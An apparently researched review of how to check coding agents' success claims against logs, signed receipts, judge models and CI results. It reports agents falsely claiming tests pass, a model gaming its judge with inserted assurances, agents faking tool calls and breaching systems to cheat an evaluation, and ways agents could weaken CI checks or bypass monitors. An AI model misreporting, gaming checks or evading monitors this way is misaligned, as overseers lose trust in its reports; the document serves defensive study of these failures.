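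Hu and colleagues distinguish whether a record is intact from whether the evidence supports the claim. Their simplest test of support accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the cited passage. The output "not all tests pass" would therefore support "all 412 tests pass", because it contains three of the four words. In all 16 trials with claims designed to exploit this weakness, the system accepted the claim, even though it rejected all 144 records the researchers had tampered with. A stricter test that also checks for conflicts between claim and source still wrongly accepted 7% of unsupported claims in a separate set of 384 pairs.

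The joint hash uses no secret key, so anyone who can rewrite the entire record could compute a new matching hash. Hu and colleagues state that they assume a trustworthy recorder. A system for coding agents would also need to sign the hash.

Evidence can be intact and correctly attached to a claim but still insufficient to support it. For example, the OpenCode plugin's test used a mock client, so even a perfect receipt for that test would not have shown whether OpenCode itself would start.

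### Comparing the reply's wording with receipts

Maxwell's Epistemic Guard signs receipts outside the agent's process and also reads the agent's reply. It uses a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and its tool servers. The proxy works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It signs a receipt for every call that records whether the call succeeded, failed, crashed or never started.

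When the agent replies, a small language model running on an ordinary processor picks out clauses that claim a completed action. The program then looks for a receipt showing a successful tool call of the right kind on the same target. For example, "I updated config.json" needs a receipt for a successful change to that file. If there isn't one, the agent gets a request to correct its reply.

| Test | Ungrounded claims caught | False alarms on sound replies | Typical delay |
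|---|---|---|---|
| 250 prepared cases | 118 of 122 (97%) | 13 of 128 (10%) | 18 ms |
| 60 live runs with deliberately caused faults | 25 of 26 (96%) | 13 of 34 (38%) | 9 ms |

The live runs are the better test of the receipts, because 100 of the 250 prepared cases came from conversations with no tools. In the live runs, 13 of the program's 38 flags were false alarms. Seven of these were raised on replies in which the agent said it had tried something and failed. That is a serious fault in a checker of success claims, because it penalizes agents for admitting failure. The other six involved tools whose names the program didn't recognize, including `git_commit`.

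Maxwell defends the high rate of false alarms because each one only leads to a retry, while a missed false claim can do lasting damage. That may be reasonable for an agent that can simply rephrase its reply, but in a coding session a retry could also mean more edits and another test run. The sample is small, and the live runs used two open-weight models, so the rates may be quite different for the agents that most developers use.

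The proxy records only calls that go through it, and Maxwell warns that direct shell access bypasses it. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex run tests through their own shell tools, so Epistemic Guard would have no receipt for those runs and could flag a true claim that the tests had passed.

The harness could send the results to a signing service instead. Claude Code can post the details of each tool call to a web address, and a service on another machine could sign them with a key that the agent's shell can't read. The service would have to receive failed calls as well as successful ones, or the record would contain no failing tests. If it used a public-key signature, as Epistemic Guard does, reviewers could verify the receipts without being able to forge them. This would help pull request reviewers, who usually can't see the session log. But by default Claude Code continues if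 the service doesn't respond, so a missing receipt wouldn't prove that the agent never ran the tests.

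## Models that check the report against the log

A script can compare "all tests pass" with an exit code, but most claims in a report describe behaviour in ordinary prose. In one SWE-chat session, an agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but its saved component loaded the next page only when the user clicked a "Load more" button. The code could have built and passed its tests either way. Catching the error requires knowing what infinite scroll means and reading the component.

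A second model can check the agent's report against the log. Few of the false claims that Yang and colleagues classified misreported a check's result, which leaves many other false claims for the model to find. The detectors described here examine the claims in the report. The evaluators that run when an agent tries to stop also use a second model, but they judge whether the agent has met a goal.

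### How FaithDetector works

Yang and colleagues built their detector, FaithDetector, with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Its inputs are the complete report and the relevant part of the session log from before the report. It works in three steps:

1. It identifies the checkable claims in the report.
2. It compares each claim with the log. The researchers' classification of false claims tells it what kinds of error to look for.
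3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the excerpt, the evidence and its reasons.

In the infinite-scroll session, the detector compared the phrase with the saved component, found the button and flagged the claim.

FaithDetector's input excludes everything that happened after the report. A user's complaint that the program still hangs, for example, would reveal the answer, and it wouldn't be available to a checker that runs before the user reads the report. The evidence in the third step matters because a developer can look it up in the log instead of trusting a second model's judgment of the first.

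### What it caught and missed

Yang and colleagues tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 reports in their random sample, using their own annotations as the correct answers. For comparison, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and logs and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" This baseline could search the log but had no classification to guide it.

They published percentages, not counts. The counts in this table are derived from those percentages and are approximate:

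| | FaithDetector | One-line request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, of about 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms, among about 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |

FaithDetector missed about a third as many false claims as the baseline and raised about half as many false alarms. Its macro-F1 score was 12.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 15.5), a difference too large to be explained by chance. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally.

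The reason FaithDetector did better is less clear. It had to label every claim it found, while the baseline could mention a few problems and stop. The baseline also wasn't given the researchers' definition of "unfaithful". Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classification. A developer might get much of the benefit without the classification by defining "unfaithful" in the prompt and asking for a verdict on every claim.

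Some of the 42 false alarms occurred because FaithDetector required more evidence for a claim than the annotators did. It flagged the `npm install` claim because the agent never looked for the generated file, while the annotators had accepted the claim without that check. A team that wants direct confirmation of every claim might prefer the detector's verdict.

A claim that FaithDetector doesn't flag is probably true, but about 1 in 30 of the unflagged claims in the test was false. With the one-line request, it was about 1 in 10. Yang and colleagues excluded claims that the annotators couldn't resolve from the log, so neither figure covers them. The test also omits any claim that nobody extracted from a report, so the true recall could be lower.

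### Why precision depends on how common false claims are

About one in five claims in this test was false. If false claims are rarer, a larger share of the detector's flags will be false alarms, even if the detector is just as good.

Suppose FaithDetector checks 10,000 claims, of which 5% are false, and makes errors at the same rates as in the test. It catches about 435 of the 500 false claims and wrongly flags about 213 of the 9,500 sound ones (2.2%), so only 67% of its 648 flags are right. If 2% of the claims are false, it catches about 174 of the 200 and raises about 220 false alarms, so most of its flags are wrong.

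| Share of claims that are false | FaithDetector's precision | Precision of the one-line request |
|---|---|---|
| 20.5%, as in the test | 91% | 79% |
| 5% | 67% | 43% |
| 2% | 44% | 23% |

A detector's error rates may change in practice, because an agent that rarely makes false claims might make subtler ones that are harder to catch. Even so, a larger share of the detector's flags can be false as agents become more honest. A team should therefore measure precision on its own sessions before it lets a detector block anything.

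Measuring a judge's false-alarm rate accurately takes many honest reports. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested model judges on 400 runs of a simulated customer-support desk, 300 of which contained one deliberately inserted fault. One judge raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, the judge's precision (the share of flagged runs that are faulty) could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

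Recall is also misleading without clean runs for comparison. Mohammadi gave another judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault had left the reply unchanged, so the judge couldn't have seen them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it flagged the clean versions of the same runs just as often. A third judge, a smaller model, flagged 397 of the 400 faulty runs, a recall of 99%, but it also flagged every clean run.

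### How Transluce reduced false alarms

Transluce faced this problem when it looked for severe overselling, which is rare. A judge with a 2% false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged more than 70 of Transluce's own 3,627 sessions, when only about four contained severe overselling.

The first safeguard was a detailed rubric. Anthropic's Claude Fable drafted it from a short description of the behaviour and some annotated sessions, and Transluce's staff reviewed it and rewrote parts. Under the rubric, the judge must collect the agent's claims, find the evidence for each and then screen out harmless cases. It must write its analysis before its verdict, quoting both the claim and the evidence. If the log doesn't clearly show that a case is severe, the judge must rate it as not severe.

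The rubric also includes an example of an honest report. The agent restored some missing settings, ran the tests and reported that all 256 passed, which matched the output. It also speculated, without evidence, about why someone had removed the settings. The rubric doesn't count this as overselling, because the speculation wouldn't change what a reasonable user does. An example like this should discourage a judge from flagging every unsupported sentence.

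Transluce's staff tried the rubric on 100 random sessions, read the cases that the judge had called severe, and revised the rubric. They revised it again after reviewing the severe cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to argue the opposite side, disagreed with the judge.

GPT-5.6 Sol received only cases that the judge had flagged as severe, so it could remove false alarms but couldn't find anything the judge had missed. Transluce doesn't report the judge's recall or precision, but says that omissions were harder to detect than active misbehaviour. For example, the judge has to check the whole session to establish that an agent never launched a required review.

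### Leaving only the wording to the model

A script can do the part of the check that requires reading the whole log. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues used a script to identify the files each agent had opened, by searching the tool outputs for lines unique to each file.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then receives the agent's final response and the script's lists of opened and unopened files, but not the log. It decides only whether the response claims a complete review, admits that some files were not opened, or omits this.

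The distinction between an omission and an overclaim can be subtle. One agent wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" when it had opened only 136 of them. The statement was true, since an agent can compile a file without reading it, but many readers would assume the agent had reviewed all 221. The benchmark counts this as an omission rather than an overclaim.

Smyth and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by having it assess each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of runs. Most disagreements were about whether a response had made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap, and both count as misleading. The judge could still make the same mistake every time, but it has fewer opportunities to do so here because the script has already established what the agent did.

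The same division of labour would suit claims about tests. In the invented parser session, a script could establish that the last test run covered 18 of 412 tests and that an edit followed it. A model would then check whether the report goes beyond those facts. This should be more reliable than having a model find the edit in a long log. But no script can extract the relevant facts for a claim like "infinite scroll", so the model has to do the whole comparison.

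### Whether a confident report can mislead the judge

A judge that reads the agent's report may take the agent's confidence as evidence of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied this with tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. The benchmark checks the final state of a database, so researchers can tell when an agent has falsely claimed success.

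Five models judged a set of about 300 runs under five prompts. Advani measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The best result across all judges and prompts was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Sonnet did no better when it also received the full task specification, including the expected actions.

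On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with a confident closing message 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion than runs in which the agent admitted failure. Part of this gap is reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. In a smaller test that better isolates the effect of wording, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of failed runs to confidently claim success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%).

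Advani also reports that judges reached an AUROC of only 0.54 on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate personal apps through code. This is weak evidence against the judges. They were asked whether each agent had completed its task, but the test measured how well their answers separated false successes from failures that the agents had admitted. The agents had failed in both groups, so even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5.

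As an alternative, Advani trained simple classifiers on the words and phrases in each run. One reached an AUROC of 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks in tau2-bench and took about a millisecond per run. According to Advani, this classifier found 72% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of the runs, while the best judge found 13%.

These two percentages aren't comparable because the tests had different shares of false successes. The published precision and recall imply that about 7% of runs were false successes in the classifier's test, compared with about 45% in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of all runs can find only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a fairer comparison, and the classifier still scores higher, at 0.83 to the judge's 0.64.

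A classifier like this could help a team decide which sessions to read first, but it needs labelled examples from similar work. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. It also doesn't identify which claim is false, so a developer would still have to search the session.

FaithDetector's results are much better than those of Advani's judges. The tests differ in several ways that could explain this. Advani used older models, which gave one verdict on a whole run, usually without writing out any reasoning. FaithDetector has to find evidence for each claim. Yang and colleagues cite Advani's study as a reason to look for evidence for each claim and to score a report's accuracy separately from task success.

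### What the judge has to read

Giving a judge the whole log doesn't guarantee that it will check the report. Mohammadi told one judge, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to check each step of a run. It flagged all 200 faults that had left the agent's reply unchanged, but only 9 of 50 false statements added to the reply. In one case, the agent wrote that it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the log. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

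Taking a majority vote of three verdicts tripled the time and didn't help, because the judge tended to make the same mistake each time. Showing the judge every step but asking only about the reply helped slightly at most. A larger model would probably do better. Still, a prompt for this job should explicitly ask for the claims in the report, as FaithDetector's procedure does, and a team should test the prompt on reports that contain invented statements.

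The judge may not need the entire log. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied false reports of completion by three small open models, many of them on tasks where a file was missing or a tool was restricted. The better of its two judges, DeepSeek-V3.2, had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.65 when it saw the final answer and the files but not the log. The score rose to 0.73 with the last 30% of the log and was the same with the full log. Xu and colleagues suspect that earlier errors and drafts distract the judge. In a coding session, though, the last 30% could leave out the only full test run, so a judge that sees only an excerpt should be able to search the rest.

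Xu and colleagues also tried a probe, a simple classifier trained on the agent model's internal activations, which uses neither the report nor the log. Its average F1 was 0.79. When the probe signalled a high risk, the system told the agent to review its evidence. With a neutral prompt, this cut one model's rate of false completion reports from 73.6% to 16.4%. Without the probe, an instruction to be honest cut the rate to 33.1%.

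A probe needs access to the model's internals, so developers who use Claude or GPT models through a coding agent can't add one themselves, though the companies that run those models could. The study used artificial tasks, however, and tested the probe on the same types of tasks it was trained on.

### Shared errors and a single dataset

Yang and colleagues designed FaithDetector and also wrote the rules for annotating the claims. If those rules overlook some kind of false claim, the detector could overlook it too without losing points. They acknowledge that their annotations, and the way they matched each method's output to the claims, may share errors with the detector. As a precaution, they kept the labels hidden during the matching. They also propose searching the original reports for claims that nobody extracted.

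An independent team could test this more directly by annotating new reports under its own definition. Transluce's rubric would be a useful comparison because it doesn't count errors that the agent couldn't easily have avoided. FaithDetector would presumably have lower precision under that rubric.

All 409 reports came from SWE-chat. Yang and colleagues excluded sessions they had used during development, so FaithDetector wasn't tested on its own training examples. They point out that the test gives little evidence of how the detector would perform on company codebases with other tools and release processes. They recommend it as support for a human reviewer, who should check the evidence and make the final decisions on deployment and security.

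### Agents that learn to get past the detector

A detector could also provide feedback for training agents to write accurate reports. Yang and colleagues warn that this might instead teach agents to evade the detector. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to simulate the output of an agent's tools. A judge scored its simulations, and the model learned to insert assurances of success into them, which raised its scores without making the simulations more accurate.

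An agent could also avoid false claims by saying very little. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing any such scoring system on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges everything. The accurate report should score best. They haven't run this test, and they say it is unknown whether training on a detector's feedback would make reports more accurate without making the work worse.

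An agent that expects a model to read its log has a reason to tamper with the log too. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. The research organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts. A judge can't find a contradiction between a false report and a log faked to match it, so in such settings it needs records that the agent can't write to.

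## Independent CI runs as evidence

CI can supply a record that the agent doesn't write. A stop hook that reruns the tests runs them on the machine where the agent has been working, which may have generated files, installed packages and settings that other copies of the project lack. CI avoids this by testing a fresh copy of one commit elsewhere.

### What makes the result independent

A CI result is independent of the agent if four conditions hold:

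- The machine starts clean, so nothing left over from the session can help the tests pass.
- The configuration is fixed in advance, so the agent doesn't choose the test command.
- The result belongs to one named commit.
- The service records the result, whatever the agent reports.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) ties each verdict to a version of the code, a version of the verifier and an environment. If the agent repairs code that failed, the repaired version needs its own verdict. An agent's report can only mark work as ready for checking, and the work is complete once evidence from outside the agent confirms it.

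Suppose the agent in the invented parser session commits and pushes its final `parser.py`. CI runs plain `pytest` on that commit, so the agent's filter and pipe have no effect. The run also can't be stale for that commit, because any later edit would produce a new commit with a different hash.

### Comparing a report with the CI result

The comparison starts with the head commit, the newest commit on the pull request's branch. GitHub's command-line tool prints its hash with `gh pr view --json headRefOid`. Cornelißen advises checking for a green check mark on the exact commit about to be merged. If an agent reports that CI is green and then pushes one more small fix, the CI run it reported is stale because it tested an earlier commit.

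The next step is to confirm that the tests ran on that commit. A project can require certain checks to pass before anyone can merge into a protected branch. But a skipped job also satisfies this requirement, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, so a reader has to open the job to see whether the tests ran.

An absence of failures can also mean that CI hasn't started. When GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, pushes changes, the project's workflows (its automated CI procedures) don't run by default until a person approves them, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Administrators have been able to turn off this approval requirement since March 2026 (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Tests then finish sooner, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or read its secrets.

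The last step is to compare the test counts in the CI log with those the agent quoted. If the agent quoted "412 passed" and the log shows "409 passed, 3 skipped", CI supports the claim for only 409 tests. CI may have skipped the other three because they need a database that the CI machine doesn't have. If the agent's total is lower than CI's, the agent probably ran only some of the tests. Some projects split their tests across several jobs, so the reader has to add up the counts.

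In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) describe a case where a glance at CI was enough to show that an agent's success claim was wrong. A contributor had asked Copilot to migrate some user-interface tests, and the first attempt failed in CI. Copilot pushed another commit and replied that "all tests are now passing", but CI failed again. After several more attempts, the contributor accepted the pull request with two integration checks still failing.

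A failed CI run doesn't always contradict the agent's report. If the test job passes but a formatting check fails, the claim that "all tests pass" is still true, even though the change isn't "ready to merge". The reader has to check each claim against the job that tests it.

### Why tests pass locally and CI fails

Holloran lists five causes of mismatches between agents' reports and CI results in web applications built with the Nuxt framework. A table pairs each cause with the command that agents must now run.

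| Cause | What happened | Command |
|---|---|---|
| A quality gate that only CI runs | In two projects, CI also audits the code for duplication and complexity. In one batch of work, 2 of 7 pull requests failed this audit | `npm run lint:ci` |
| A type check that nothing else runs | The test program, Vitest, removes type annotations without checking them. CI found a mock object of the wrong type | `npm run typecheck` |
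| A build that only production runs | An import worked in development and in tests, but the production build changed its path and couldn't find the file | `npm run build`, if the change affects imports or module layout |
| A missing setup step | In a fresh copy of a project, the tests fail until a command generates some configuration files | `npx nuxt prepare` |
| A different runtime version | All 3,933 tests passed on a machine with version 24 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. One then failed twice in CI, and the project specified version 26 | `npm run test:ci` under the specified version, if a CI failure seems unrelated to the change |

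In the first three cases, "tests pass" could have been accurate. One agent reported that the linter, the CI audit and the full test suite had all passed, but a type check it hadn't mentioned failed. A log checker would have marked the test claim as supported.

The setup step fits the list less well because, as Holloran describes it, the missing files made tests fail locally, and several agents lost time working out why. A difference in setup can still cause a false success if the agent's copy already has the generated files and CI doesn't create them.

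The runtime case depended partly on timing. The test set a cookie that should have expired immediately, but the simulated browser discards a cookie only when the clock has moved past its expiry time. Node 26 ran fast enough to read the cookie within the same millisecond, before it was discarded. A test this sensitive to timing could give different results on two machines with the same version of Node.

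Holloran's remedy is to require agents to run exactly what CI runs. They install dependencies from scratch with `npm ci` and use `test:ci` instead of `test`. If they rename or remove a CI job, they must also search the test folder for its name, which could have caught the renamed job that broke two pull requests.

Running CI's commands locally makes the agent's report more likely to agree with CI, but the local run still isn't independent. The agent's machine may have a different operating system or leftover files. The tool `act` removes some of these differences by simulating GitHub Actions workflows in local containers. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) recommend in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* that agents use it before opening a pull request.

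### How often agents' pull requests fail CI

Most of the wider evidence published in 2026 comes from pull requests that agents opened in 2025, so current agents may do better. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 99,930 workflow runs on pull requests by five agents. About 75% of the runs succeeded, and the rest failed or were cancelled. A pull request can have many runs, so this doesn't mean a quarter of pull requests ended in failure.

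Developers sometimes merge pull requests despite failed CI checks. Cynthia and colleagues studied 6,819 agent pull requests that developers had accepted by August 2025. They report check failures for 16.5% of those from a project's core developers and 20.0% of those from less involved contributors. Another 11.2% and 19.1%, respectively, had no checks. The researchers note that some of the failures may have been unrelated to the agent's change.

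In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests and attributed 99 (17%) mainly to failed builds or tests. In their full set of 33,596 pull requests, each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found signs of technical failure in 126 of 353 rejected pull requests (36%), but that category also includes reviewers' comments that the change didn't work.

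These figures are not rates of false claims, because an agent may have admitted that the tests failed or not mentioned them. None of the studies compares the test results agents reported with those CI recorded. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* comes closest, but it checks agents' claims and last test runs against its own grader, not a project's CI.

In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) advise checking generated statements about CI against the recorded results. Their audit examined statements by a model that judged pull requests, not by the agents that wrote them. Of the judge's 147 findings that mentioned CI, 56 were about pull requests whose checks had passed, but the audit didn't establish whether those findings misreported the result.

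A proper comparison of agents' claims with CI results looks feasible with existing data. Ehsani and colleagues retrieved the CI status of the last commit in every pull request they studied, and the agents' pull request descriptions are public too. A program could extract each "tests pass" claim and compare it with the result of the test job on the commit the agent was describing. It would have to ignore failures in unrelated jobs, or it would count many accurate claims as false.

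### When a green result misleads

A green result covers only the checks the project has configured. In Holloran's production-build case, the linter and the tests passed, and only a trial deployment on the hosting service Netlify ran the real build. Without that trial, the project would have had a green result for code that couldn't be deployed. The tests may also be too weak to reveal a fault.

Flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably on the same code, can produce false passes as well as false failures. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) studied almost 4.9 million CI builds from 1,960 Java projects, collected in 2023 and 2024. Developers had rerun 52,610 of these builds, not counting reruns that only released a build awaiting approval. In 35,634 of the rerun builds (68%), at least one job both passed and failed with no change to the code.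 *Stuck on Red?* (2026) cites another study of Java projects in which rerunning changed the outcome in only about a third of cases.

Neither share applies to CI failures in general, because developers rerun the builds they already suspect of being flaky. Ge and Zhang identified only 0.7% of all builds in their data as flaky. The true share is probably higher, since a flaky build goes undetected if nobody reruns it.

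A flaky failure can make an accurate report look false, and a rerun often corrects this. But reruns can hide a real bug. Suppose a bug makes a test fail in half of all runs. If the agent can run CI up to three times, the chance of at least one green result is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. GitHub records each build's attempt number in the `run_attempt` field, so a checker can see that a pass came on the third try and look at the earlier failures.

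A passing result can also go out of date without a new commit. Holloran's projects run `npm audit`, which compares a project's dependencies with a live database of known vulnerabilities. One pull request passed at 03:13 and failed at 03:20 because someone had published a new advisory in between. Holloran's system now looks up the CI results again with `gh pr checks` just before it requests a review. This command shows the latest recorded results without rerunning the checks, so it catches such a change only if CI has run again. A project whose checks depend on live data needs a fresh run shortly before merging.

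### Testing the merged code

Two branches can each pass their tests and still fail once they are merged. Suppose one agent renames a function and updates every call to it, while another agent adds a new call under the old name. All tests pass on both branches. After the merge, the new call refers to a function that no longer exists, although neither agent made a false claim about its own branch.

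GitHub's strict required checks can prevent this. They require a branch to be up to date with the target branch before anyone can merge it, so the second agent would have to bring in the renamed function and run the tests again. The loose setting allows the merge without this step. In a busy project, the strict setting causes many extra builds, because every merge puts the other open branches out of date.

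After a pull request passes its required checks, someone with write access adds it to a merge queue. GitHub then creates a temporary branch that contains the latest target branch, any pull requests ahead in the queue, and the new change. It runs the required checks on that branch and merges the pull request only if they pass.

The merge queue's temporary branch has a different commit hash from the pull request, according to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*. A checker that looks up only the pull request's head commit will therefore miss the result for the merged code. The project also has to add the `merge_group` event to its CI workflow's triggers. Otherwise the required check never reports a result and the merge fails, which is inconvenient but doesn't let unchecked code through.

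Mergify, which sells a merge queue, has measured how often the queue catches such conflicts. Danjou's *AI-assisted PRs break main half as often as human ones* reports on 153,000 merges by about 160 teams over 90 days. Where two to five engineers shared a repository, about 1 in 130 pull requests that had passed CI would have broken the main branch. With more than forty engineers, the rate was 1 in 8. Mergify has a commercial interest in these figures, but the increase makes sense because larger teams have more changes in progress at once.

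The rate was 1.9% for AI-assisted pull requests and 4.4% for the others, even though the AI-assisted ones were larger on average. This doesn't establish that agents write safer code. Mergify could identify only tools that sign their commits, so the second group includes an unknown amount of AI-assisted work. Danjou also acknowledges that teams that keep those signatures may be more careful.

These protections work only if they apply to the agent. GitHub exempts administrators by default, so an agent working with an administrator's credentials could merge despite a failed check unless the project turns off this exemption. A project can also specify which app must report a required check. This stops an agent with write permission from posting its own passing status, but the agent could still change what that app runs.

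### When the agent edits the CI configuration

A project's CI configuration is normally stored in the repository, where an agent can edit it like any other file. In the parser project, an agent could change the test command from `pytest` to `pytest -k parser` or `pytest || true`. CI would then run the weaker command on a clean machine and record a green result for the right commit.

Ghaleb found that CI configuration files made up 7,817 of the agents' 711,923 file changes, or about 1.1%. (The 3.25% in the study's abstract covers all files in the YAML format, which has many other uses.) Agents edited CI configuration in 2,383 pull requests, about 7% of the total, and nearly all of these edits were for GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service.

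Ghaleb then compared the share of successful workflow runs in pull requests that changed GitHub Actions files with the share in those that didn't:

| Agent | Without configuration changes | With configuration changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 72.4% | 78.4% |
| Copilot | 68.8% | 74.8% |
| Cursor | 79.1% | 83.1% |
| Devin | 81.3% | 83.2% |
| Codex | 64.1% | 64.0% |
| All five | 74.9% | 75.6% |

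The overall difference is small enough to be chance. The increases for Copilot, Cursor and Devin are statistically significant, and Ghaleb suggests that agents may write configuration changes more carefully, test them more thoroughly or keep them simpler. But weaker checks would also raise the success rate, for example if an agent deleted a failing job. The study didn't examine whether the edits removed or loosened any checks, so its results don't show that a passing run after such an edit is as trustworthy as one before it. For the same reason, they give little support to Ghaleb's suggestion that most of these changes may not need extra scrutiny.

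Soualhi and Suleiman use the term "circular verification failure" for a pull request that alters the workflow meant to validate it. They studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in which agents had changed both application code and deployment infrastructure, which includes containers and server settings as well as CI files. In their two datasets, 43% and 56% of these pull requests had no comment or review from anyone but the author. The higher figure comes from only 80 pull requests.

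A green result can't justify a change to what "green" means, so someone other than the agent has to approve that change. On GitHub, a project can do this with a CODEOWNERS file, which assigns owners to particular paths:

```
/.github/workflows/   @example/ci-team
/.github/CODEOWNERS   @example/ci-team
```

If the project also requires reviews from code owners, nobody can merge a change to these paths without the team's approval. The second line keeps an agent from removing the first without that approval. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend such a rule for infrastructure files, along with turning off automatic merging and requiring approval from at least one person other than the author. When Copilot opens a pull request, GitHub already doesn't count approval from the person who requested the work toward the required number.

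The reviewer should compare the jobs and test counts from before and after the edit. A drop from 412 tests to 380 needs an explanation even if every remaining test passes. Putting the configuration change in a separate pull request also helps, because CI then checks the new code under the old rules first.

The path rule doesn't cover everything that determines what CI runs. In Holloran's projects, the workflow calls `npm run test:ci`, but the project's `package.json` file defines what that command does. An agent could add a filter there without touching the workflow folder. Pytest's configuration files leave the same gap in Python projects. These files often change for ordinary reasons, so requiring the CI team's approval for every edit would be a nuisance. A script could instead request approval only when an edit changes a test command or its options.

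## What real test runs and green builds leave unproved

An agent can run real tests, quote the output accurately and pass CI, yet still make a false report. Its evidence may come from a different branch, version or program from the one in the claim, or its tests may be too weak to detect the fault. A checker that only compares the report with the log will accept the report in both cases, because the quoted result is genuine.

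### Real evidence about the wrong thing

In four of the cases that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent's evidence was real but didn't prove its claim. In one, an agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had pushed to the wrong repository. The user discovered this only because the pull request still showed conflicts. The evidence didn't include the pull request's head commit, whose hash should have matched that of the agent's merge commit.

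Another agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR" after the pull request had merged without it. Checking the branch would have seemed to confirm the claim, because the branch did contain the fix. The merge time, which `gh pr view --json state,mergedAt` prints, is the better check. If the fix was made after the merge, the merged code can't include it.

The agent that reported production as "deployed and healthy" relied on a health result for an older commit. To support the claim, it needed the hash of the commit running in production. A careful reader could have caught this error from the log alone, because the deployment result included the older hash.

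The last case is the OpenCode plugin, which the agent had tested only with a mock client. No existing record could have settled the agent's claim about it, so someone had to start OpenCode with the plugin installed and look at the result. Until then, the agent could accurately have reported that the plugin initialised with a mock client and that nobody had tested it in OpenCode. Yang and colleagues suggest similar wording.

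A hook could check the first three claims by comparing hashes or times whenever an agent reports that it has pushed, merged or deployed something. The plugin claim is harder to check automatically, because the checker has to recognise that a mock client is a poor substitute for OpenCode.

### How many false claims log matching could catch

Of the 339 admitted claims in the study's classification, 13 misreport an action and 21 misreport the outcome of a check. These are the errors that log matching is designed for, and they make up at most 34 claims, or 10%. (The number could be slightly lower because some claims have more than one label.)

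Simple matching wouldn't catch all of these either. One agent said it had added tooltips in seven places, including a chart button. It had created the tooltip component and imported it into the button's file, but never added it to the button. A script that looked for an edit to that file would have accepted the claim.

A more capable script could also compare reported numbers and commit hashes with the record. It would catch up to 11 misreported quantities and 12 claims about the wrong version, bringing the total to at most 57 claims (17%). Most of the rest are among the 235 claims (69.3%) that overstate success. For example, an agent that had to add a dropdown to a page updated one form, passed a build and reported, "All changes are in place." The page had separate inline controls that still used text boxes. The log contained a real edit and a real build, so a checker could have caught the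 error only if it had information about the other controls.

The 10% could easily be too low, because it is based only on errors that users challenged. Stale runs, the typical fault in the two audits of real sessions, would rarely have given users a reason to complain.

Even a moderate difference in how often users notice errors would matter. Suppose users challenged only a tenth of the false claims that misreport actions or checks, but half of all other false claims. The 34 claims of the first kind would then represent 340, the other 305 would represent 610, and the share that log matching could address would be 36%. These rates are invented, and there is also a bias in the other direction, because an agent may admit an error more readily when the log plainly contradicts it. Sorting the unfaithful claims in Yang and colleagues' random sample into the same subtypes would give a better estimate.

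### Why an agent's own passing tests can be poor evidence

Even a passing test that is relevant to the claim can prove little. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build 73 software features in stages, each extending the agent's earlier code. The agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, could write and run their own tests. After each stage, the researchers ran hidden tests of the new behaviour without telling the agent the result.

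| Stages | Share that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| The agent's last test run passed | 52.7% |
| The agent's last test run failed | 45.2% |
| The agent's last test run passed, but the previous stage had failed | 24.5% |
| The agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion | 54.9% |
| The agent's checks covered only some criteria | 42.1% |

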